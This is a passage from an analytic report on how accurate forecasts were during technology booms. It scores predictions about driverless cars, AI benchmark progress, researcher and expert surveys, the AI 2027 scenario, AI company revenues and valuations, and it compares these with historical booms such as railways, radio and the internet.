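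Fortune (2015), which reported that second remark, added that most car executives thought a commercial driverless car was a decade or more away. Ten months later Ford announced one for 2021, and Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) described that date as in line with most of the industry. If both reports are right, carmakers brought their forecasts forward by about four years in less than a year. In the meantime, General Motors (GM) invested $500 million in the ride-hailing company Lyft and bought Cruise, a driverless-car start-up. Carmakers may have moved their dates as much out of fear of falling behind as because of technical progress.

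| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Deadline | Closest definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars | September 2017 | One mapped area |
| Chris Urmson, Google | October 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence | October 2019 | Anywhere |
| Ford | August 2016 | High-volume car with no steering wheel, in use for ride-hailing | End of 2021 | Large fleets in several cities |
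| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Most rides |
| Google | October 2016 | The technology is on the market | Start of 2020 | One mapped area |
| GM | November 2017 | Launch at scale in several dense cities | End of 2019 | Large fleets in several cities |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million Teslas can drive themselves | Mid-2020 | Anywhere |

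Some of these were closer to goals than forecasts. Urmson called his a goal, and Ford announced an "intent". GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. But he was speaking to investors, who were likely to treat the date as a forecast.

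Lyft's co-founder, Zimmer, made the boldest claims. He wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that he also expected Lyft to have no human drivers by then.

In February 2018 Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself across the United States within six months, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. That November he expected full self-driving in 2019. In April 2019 he was "very confident" of Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 2020, at least where regulators allowed them, Smart Cities Dive reported. The milestones differ slightly, but the date kept moving later, so the forecasts fail Nordhaus's test of revisions.

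### Sceptics in the field

John Leonard, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, admired Google's cars but thought that robots' perception had to improve greatly before companies could deploy them widely. He pointed out in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* that Google mapped its routes in advance and had people mark the stop signs, traffic lights and crosswalks. This preparation made the task much easier than driving on an unfamiliar street. In 2013 *Technology Review* argued that a car able to handle any real-world situation would need far smarter AI than anyone had built, according to an extract in *Why Self-Driving Cars Are Still a Long Way Down the Road*.

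Urmson had become more cautious by June 2019, when he was running Aurora, a driverless-car company he had co-founded. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years, but thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. He gave separate dates for a small deployment and a universal one, which avoided the ambiguity in most of the earlier forecasts.

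### The long list of rare situations

Dmitri Dolgov, a leader of Google's project, told Fortune (2016) that its engineers had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years. They then spent most of their time on the other 10%, which included construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. Each is uncommon, but there are so many kinds of uncommon event that a car often encounters one.

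A simplified example shows why the last part takes so long. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. After a test fleet has driven m miles, the share of these situations that it has never met is about:

e^(−m ÷ 10,000,000)

Google's cars had driven about 300,000 miles by September 2012. If there were 1,000 kinds of rare situation on the road, each arising on average once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have met only about 30 of them by then. After 30 million miles, it would still not have met about 50, and a car would run into one of those about once every 200,000 miles.

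That is not good enough if the car handles unseen situations badly. Human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles on the city streets where Waymo, the successor to Google's driverless car project, operates, according to the company. In the example, if every unseen situation led to an injury, the car would be more dangerous than a human driver even after 30 million miles of testing. Real cars can often cope with something new, and engineers can simulate events that the fleet has never met, so progress need not be this slow. Restricting the cars to one mapped area also reduces the number of situations they can meet, which helps explain why services of that kind came first.

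The forecasters knew about this problem. At the press conference where he made his five-year forecast, Brin said his team worried "night and day" about rare possibilities and faced "a long list of eventualities". No Google car had then gone more than about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by its driver, which Brin called inadequate. He misjudged how long the list would take to work through, and he could not have measured that directly, because nobody can count situations that have not yet come up.

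### The bust

Uber agreed in December 2020 to hand its driverless unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in the company. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the start-up developing Ford's driverless system, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

The decline of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, began with a rare kind of crash in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company halted its service nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

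Forecasts at the low point were gloomy but vague. When Argo closed, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. The same month, *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran an article headlined *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*.

The headline was soon out of date. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Farley's forecast has held up better because it was about cars that both work and make a profit, but he gave no date, so nobody can score it properly.

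Some forecasts remained cautious during the revival. In November 2025 Lyft's new chief executive, David Risher, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars would not be in widespread use for "years and years and years". Like Zimmer, he had a business reason for his view, since Lyft still depended on its human drivers. In March 2025 more than a million people a year were still driving for Lyft, according to *Lyft's autonomous revolution* (Bird, 2025).

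### Driverless cars in late 2026

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Compton (2026) counts 14 cities where the public could use the service (*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). DiMauro (2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed (*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

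Forecasters had already overestimated the revival. eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026 if the growth of 2023 to 2025 continued. Rides had been doubling about every five months, a pace that would have brought them to about 3.5 million a week by November 2026, several times the actual figure. As with internet traffic in the 1990s, the forecast extrapolated from a short period of unusually fast growth. Waymo also has to find enough passengers for its cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

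In Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

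Waymo's comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where its cars have had trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from its freeways after three had entered a construction closure near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). State officials had already restricted them after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five operating areas where it had opened them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Dolgov had listed construction zones as an unsolved problem ten years earlier.

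Musk's deadline for Tesla's first robotaxis was the end of 2020, but Tesla did not open rides without a safety monitor to the public until January 2026, in Austin. Liu (2026), in China's *National Business Daily*, reported that only about 20 cars were running without monitors that June, although Musk had planned a fleet of 500 by the end of 2025. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, in Texas, and riders had spotted 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). The number registered was about a thousandth of the million self-driving Teslas that Musk had forecast for 2020.

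### How late were the forecasts?

The table scores every forecast against the same three milestones, whatever its original wording. Waymo reached the first in October 2020, when it opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. The second, 250,000 rides a week, is a rough marker for large fleets in several cities. Driverless cars had not reached the third by December 2026.

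| Forecast | One mapped area | 250,000 rides a week | Anywhere, or most rides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brin, 2012 | 3.0 years late | 7.6 years late | At least 9.2 years late |
| Urmson, 2015 | 1.0 year late | 5.5 years late | At least 7.2 years late |
| Ford, 2016 | 1.2 years early | 3.3 years late | At least 4.9 years late |
| Zimmer, 2016 | 0.9 years early | 3.6 years late | At least 5.2 years late |
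| Google, 2016 | 0.8 years late | 5.3 years late | At least 6.9 years late |
| GM, 2017 | 0.8 years late | 5.3 years late | At least 6.9 years late |
| Musk, 2019 | 0.3 years late | 4.8 years late | At least 6.4 years late |

The median forecast was too early by ten months for driving in one mapped area, by a little over five years for large fleets, and by at least 6.9 years for driving anywhere or providing most rides. The same seven forecasts could therefore support either a defense or a criticism of the industry's record, depending on the milestone chosen.

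The first column makes most of the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Zimmer did not predict a small service near Phoenix, so Waymo's launch of one did not make his forecast early. By the definition closest to each forecast's wording, Google's 2016 forecast was less than a year late, Brin's was three years late, GM's was roughly five years late and Ford's roughly three. The other three had still not come true. Even this measure overstates the accuracy of GM's and Ford's forecasts, because another company reached the milestone, and Ford's investors gained nothing from Waymo's success.

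Urmson's 2019 forecast of a few hundred to a few thousand cars was much more accurate. If Waymo's rides grew at a steady rate between May 2023 and April 2025, the company was giving about 60,000 a week in June 2024. At the late-2026 average of about 125 weekly rides per car, that would have required roughly 500 cars, which is within his range. Urmson had the advantage of forecasting seven years after Brin, when the difficulty of the remaining problems was much clearer.

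GM may also have been right about revenue. Ammann told investors in 2017 that one driverless car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its lifetime, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary GM car, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Waymo's average of 125 rides a week per car comes to 6,500 a year. At an assumed $15 a ride, that would bring in $97,500 a year, or $390,000 in four years. The estimate leaves out cleaning, charging, repairs and remote staff, so it is a poor guide to profit. GM had left the business by the time Waymo reached this volume.

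## Forecasts of AI capability and revenue since 2016

In a spring 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to perform various tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by early 2022, and a program to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050. Robots still could not fold laundry that well in early 2022, but by 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems far harder than the Putnam's.

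Most errors since then have been in the same direction. Forecasts of AI's test scores, especially in mathematics, have usually been too low. Revenue forecasts were also too low until autumn 2026. The overestimates were mostly about robots, the replacement of human workers, and dates announced by company leaders.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 21% responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, to which Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve. They then averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of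 AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two larger surveys with nearly the same questions.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also gave a date of 2060, although it required machines to do only "almost every" task. A small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a change that could easily be chance. Elon Musk's dates for driverless cars, by contrast,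 slipped by a year every year.

The average combines widely different forecasts. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The wording of the question mattered almost as much. In 2023, half the respondents estimated when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years. The other half estimated the chance for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and about 2057.

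Nobody can score those dates yet, but the 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones. If a group is well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before the group's median dates, so one early arrival proves little, and the size of some of the errors is more informative.

| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not achieved by then |
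| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | Achieved by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Achieved by 2026, at least 24 years early |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | About 2060 | Partly achieved by 2026 |

The last milestone is hard to judge because it requires AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the author decided the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous.

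Researchers did not become steadily more optimistic as the boom went on. In later surveys, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and her colleagues could compare with the 2016 survey. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered another survey, and their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the seven, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

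These researchers are insiders, but the dates they forecast for mathematics were decades too late, the opposite of Simon and Minsky's error.

### Forecasts with stated probabilities

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition math problems, and the best program at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this pace was wildly fast, but a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022.

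The forecasters had thought there was almost no chance of such a high score in 2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions from high school to professional level, expecting a top score of 57% when the best model reached 68%. Their forecasts for two image and video recognition benchmarks were closer. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. He seems to have corrected his expectations after one year of poor forecasts.

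The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 were either specialists in fields such as AI, climate and biology, or superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions mostly about politics and world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

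| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on all four. If the results were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities:

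2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = about 65

The evidence would then favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But all four results came from rapid progress in the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

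The participants were far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture while being too pessimistic about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000. The machines captured 10,000 tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

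Estimates of small probabilities, such as 2.3%, also depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a criticism of one of the institute's later surveys, describes an experiment on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered as "1 in X" gave a probability of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

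A group of AI enthusiasts did better, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, forecast the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
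| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, though two of those were very close. The fifth, for software, was too high. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accurate forecasts for one year do not show whose longer-term forecast is right.

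The group was less accurate about consequences. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about 3.2 times the actual share of about 0.6%.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

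In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first rounds, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast was much bolder than the researchers' answer of 2054, but OpenAI's announcement still came 14 years before 2040. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

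Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he was wrong partly because he misread the early scores. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% has risen only two points, and a forecaster who keeps adding two points a year will expect little progress, but four more doublings would bring the score to 64%. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, so he had some reason to find that others had underestimated the pace of progress, but he counted his own forecasts as failures too.

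*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results of the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question used a measure called the time horizon, devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At an 80% success rate, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he thought his figure was on track. If he is right, the experts' size error will be 0.57.

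The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, under the same condition.

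News reports can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. To reach an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability must be:

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

That is halfway between the 50% date and the 75% date, or roughly 2057.

### Dates from Hinton, Amodei and other leaders

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, with a deadline of 2021. Hospitals were still training and employing radiologists in 2026, so his advice was also wrong by the longer deadline. Hinton had combined a capability forecast with a demand forecast. Even if a program read scans better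 than radiologists, hospitals might not need fewer of them, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that AI was not writing 90% of code six months later. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, Amodei then said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic, and later said that it held for many teams there.

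The forecast about AI-written code was wrong if it covered code written anywhere, which is the natural reading. It was roughly right if it covered only the programmers at one AI company, but that is weak evidence about programmers elsewhere. The share of code that AI writes also depends on how many programmers use the tools, as well as on how good the tools are.

AI Forecast Ledger lists two more failed forecasts by company leaders. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Of the site's five settled forecasts, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. But the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them all. Of its 69 predictions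 from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true and 13 partly did. Neither record includes probabilities, so neither can show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

Todd found that mainly company leaders expected too much, and that they were not far off. By his estimate, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as forecast. Sergey Brin's forecast for driverless cars falls in the same range, since he allowed five years and a service in one mapped area took eight.

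In one of the boldest forecasts, Anthropic's executives said they expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for long periods. At the start of 2026, an editor in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) thought this was too soon because too many technical problems remained. AI's results in mathematics have since made the prediction about matching Nobel Prize winners look more plausible, at least in that discipline.

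### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research, and progress accelerates until AI far exceeds human ability in 2027. The authors meant it to show the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later than the scenario's because progress could fall much further behind it than it could get ahead.

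Early in 2026 the authors scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take:

12 ÷ 0.65 = 18.5 months

By the summer of 2026 their estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

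Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that others were also shortening their forecasts that month.

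The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026.

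This was a large revision to base mainly on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The authors also want companies to pause or slow development, and a near date strengthens their case. But they had published the evidence that events were running behind their scenario, and had moved their dates back when progress seemed slower. Their revisions have gone in both directions, which makes them more reassuring than Musk's, which always went the same way.

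### High scores and ordinary work

The hardest tier of FrontierMath shows how fast test scores have risen. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI introduced that tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Time horizons have grown quickly too. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, reported in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. With success set at 50%, the best time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours among public models. In March 2025 METR's best estimate of the doubling time was about seven months. Extending that trend for 20 months would have given:

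1 hour × 2^(20 ÷ 7) = 7.2 hours

The size error is 0.27, although the two measurements are not strictly comparable because METR has since moved to harder tasks. Extending the trend failed here because growth had sped up, whereas a forecaster who did the same with internet traffic in 1997 went wrong because growth had slowed.

Models with high benchmark scores have not always done reliable work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own office, and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Staff graded OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% of that standard on average, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt,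 and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's test involves one small organisation that specialises in AI research, so it may not represent office work in general. But it shows how a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still overestimate how much work AI would take over. Benchmarks usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and much office work has neither. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but useful at the slower rate sceptics predicted.

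The adoption figures only partly support him. Most of the expert panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, a size error of 0.7. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and they were right, so claims that AI would soon replace whole groups of workers were exaggerated.

### Revenue and spending

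AI companies usually publish annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. The enthusiasts who forecast the 2025 benchmarks well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year, but the actual total was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion. The timing error was small because revenue grew so fast, passing $16 billion only about five months before the end of 2025.

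| Forecast | Forecast value | Actual value | Size error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 421 forecasters: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 0.58 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | 0.9 or less |
| OpenAI's own hopes: November 2026 | About $62.5 billion | $50 billion | 1.25 |

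The last row marks a change. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months and, at the end of November, was 20% below what the company had hoped for. People at the company blamed customers not spending more and the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) about its newer businesses in advertising and cybersecurity (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

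OpenAI's two flat months make the higher forecasts less likely to come true. Todd expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. In September Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly $115 billion between them, so their revenue would have to nearly double in three months. Two months at one company do not show that demand for AI has stopped growing, though, and some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic.

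Costs have grown along with revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest reported quarter was $13.5 billion, which exceeds its revenue of $12.5 billion a quarter ($50 billion annualised). The consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they were expected to want, and that they would fall $800 billion short. That implies revenue of $1.2 trillion, so the companies would be planning for about 1.7 times what they would earn. The combined revenue forecasts for British railways in the 1840s were too high by the same factor, but Bain's figure is a forecast that nobody can check until 2030.

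Share prices contain return forecasts as well. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected, after a fall in AI shares that autumn. That was about 23 times its annualised revenue in September. Suppose that in ten years investors will pay only five times revenue, that the company pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. Revenue must then grow by a factor of:

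(23 ÷ 5) × 1.10¹⁰ = 12, or 28% a year for ten years

Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but RCA had also been growing at close to the rate its 1929 share price required.

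## Whether booms make forecasts worse, and why

It is too early to tell whether the buyers of Anthropic's shares paid too much, but the target dates of most forecasts made in earlier booms have passed. The table compares the eight cases. A size error above 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Case | Kind of forecast | Who made it | Size error | Timing error | Forecasts after the bust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
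| British railways, 1836 | Demand (revenue) | Traffic takers | 1.24 | 2 to 3 years late | – |
| | Cost | Engineers | 0.49 | – | – |
| | Return | Promoters | 2.3 | – | – |
| British railways, 1840s | Demand (revenue) | Traffic takers | About 1.7 | 6 years late | Too low |
| Radio | Demand (sales up to 1925) | Company heads, a trade association, a business forecaster | 0.89 to 1.63 | Up to 4 years late | Too low for ownership, closer for revenue |
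| | Return (implied by RCA's 1929 share price) | Investors | About 23 | – | – |
| Internet | Demand (traffic) | Network executives | Almost 10,000 over five years | Not reached by 2010 | Too high |
| | Demand (online shopping, forecast in 2000 for 2005) | Market researchers | 3.0 | 9 years late | About right for growth |
| Wall Street, 2000 | Return (profits in five years) | Bank analysts | About 1.5 | About 7 years late | Too high, then about right |
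| AI, 1956–73 | Capability | Researchers | – | 30 years late for chess | Few dates given |
| Expert systems | Demand (sales) | Market researchers, consultants | 1 to 13 or more | 7 to 12 years late for the highest | Too high |
| Driverless cars | Capability | Company heads | – | 0.8 years late in one mapped area, at least 6.9 elsewhere | Gloomy but undated |
| AI since 2016 | Capability | Researchers | – | Late for robots, up to 28 years early for mathematics | Too soon to say |
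| | Demand (revenue in 2025) | AI enthusiasts | 0.53 | 5 months early | Too soon to say |

Forecasts of returns were the most consistently too high. This was true on the railways, at RCA and on Wall Street, and no scored case contradicts it. This is partly because returns also depend on cost, demand and competition. The size of these errors is less certain than their direction. RCA's figure, for example, comes from the highest share price of 1929, when the implied forecast was most extreme.

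Forecasts of AI capabilities show no such bias. A computer beat the world chess champion 30 years later than Simon predicted, but AI reached several milestones in mathematics decades before researchers expected.

Demand forecasts made early in a boom were often too low or about right, including Sarnoff's for radio, the 1997 forecasts of online shopping and most forecasts of AI revenue made before autumn 2026. Railway promoters in 1845 and Forrester in 2000 made their forecasts after years of rapid growth, and these were far too high. One firm's 1983 forecast of the AI market is an exception, because it was made near the start of the expert systems boom and was still nine times too high.

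Experts turn pessimistic after a bust less regularly than Amara's law might suggest. Railway experts in the 1850s thought traffic had peaked, and in 2022 a magazine declared in a headline that driverless cars were going nowhere. But forecasts of internet traffic, AI sales and company profits stayed too high for at least a year or two after prices fell.

### What eight cases cannot establish

Six of the eight cases lean towards optimism, AI since 2016 leans the other way and radio is mixed. If forecasts were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of at least six optimistic cases out of the seven clear ones would be:

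(7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 6%

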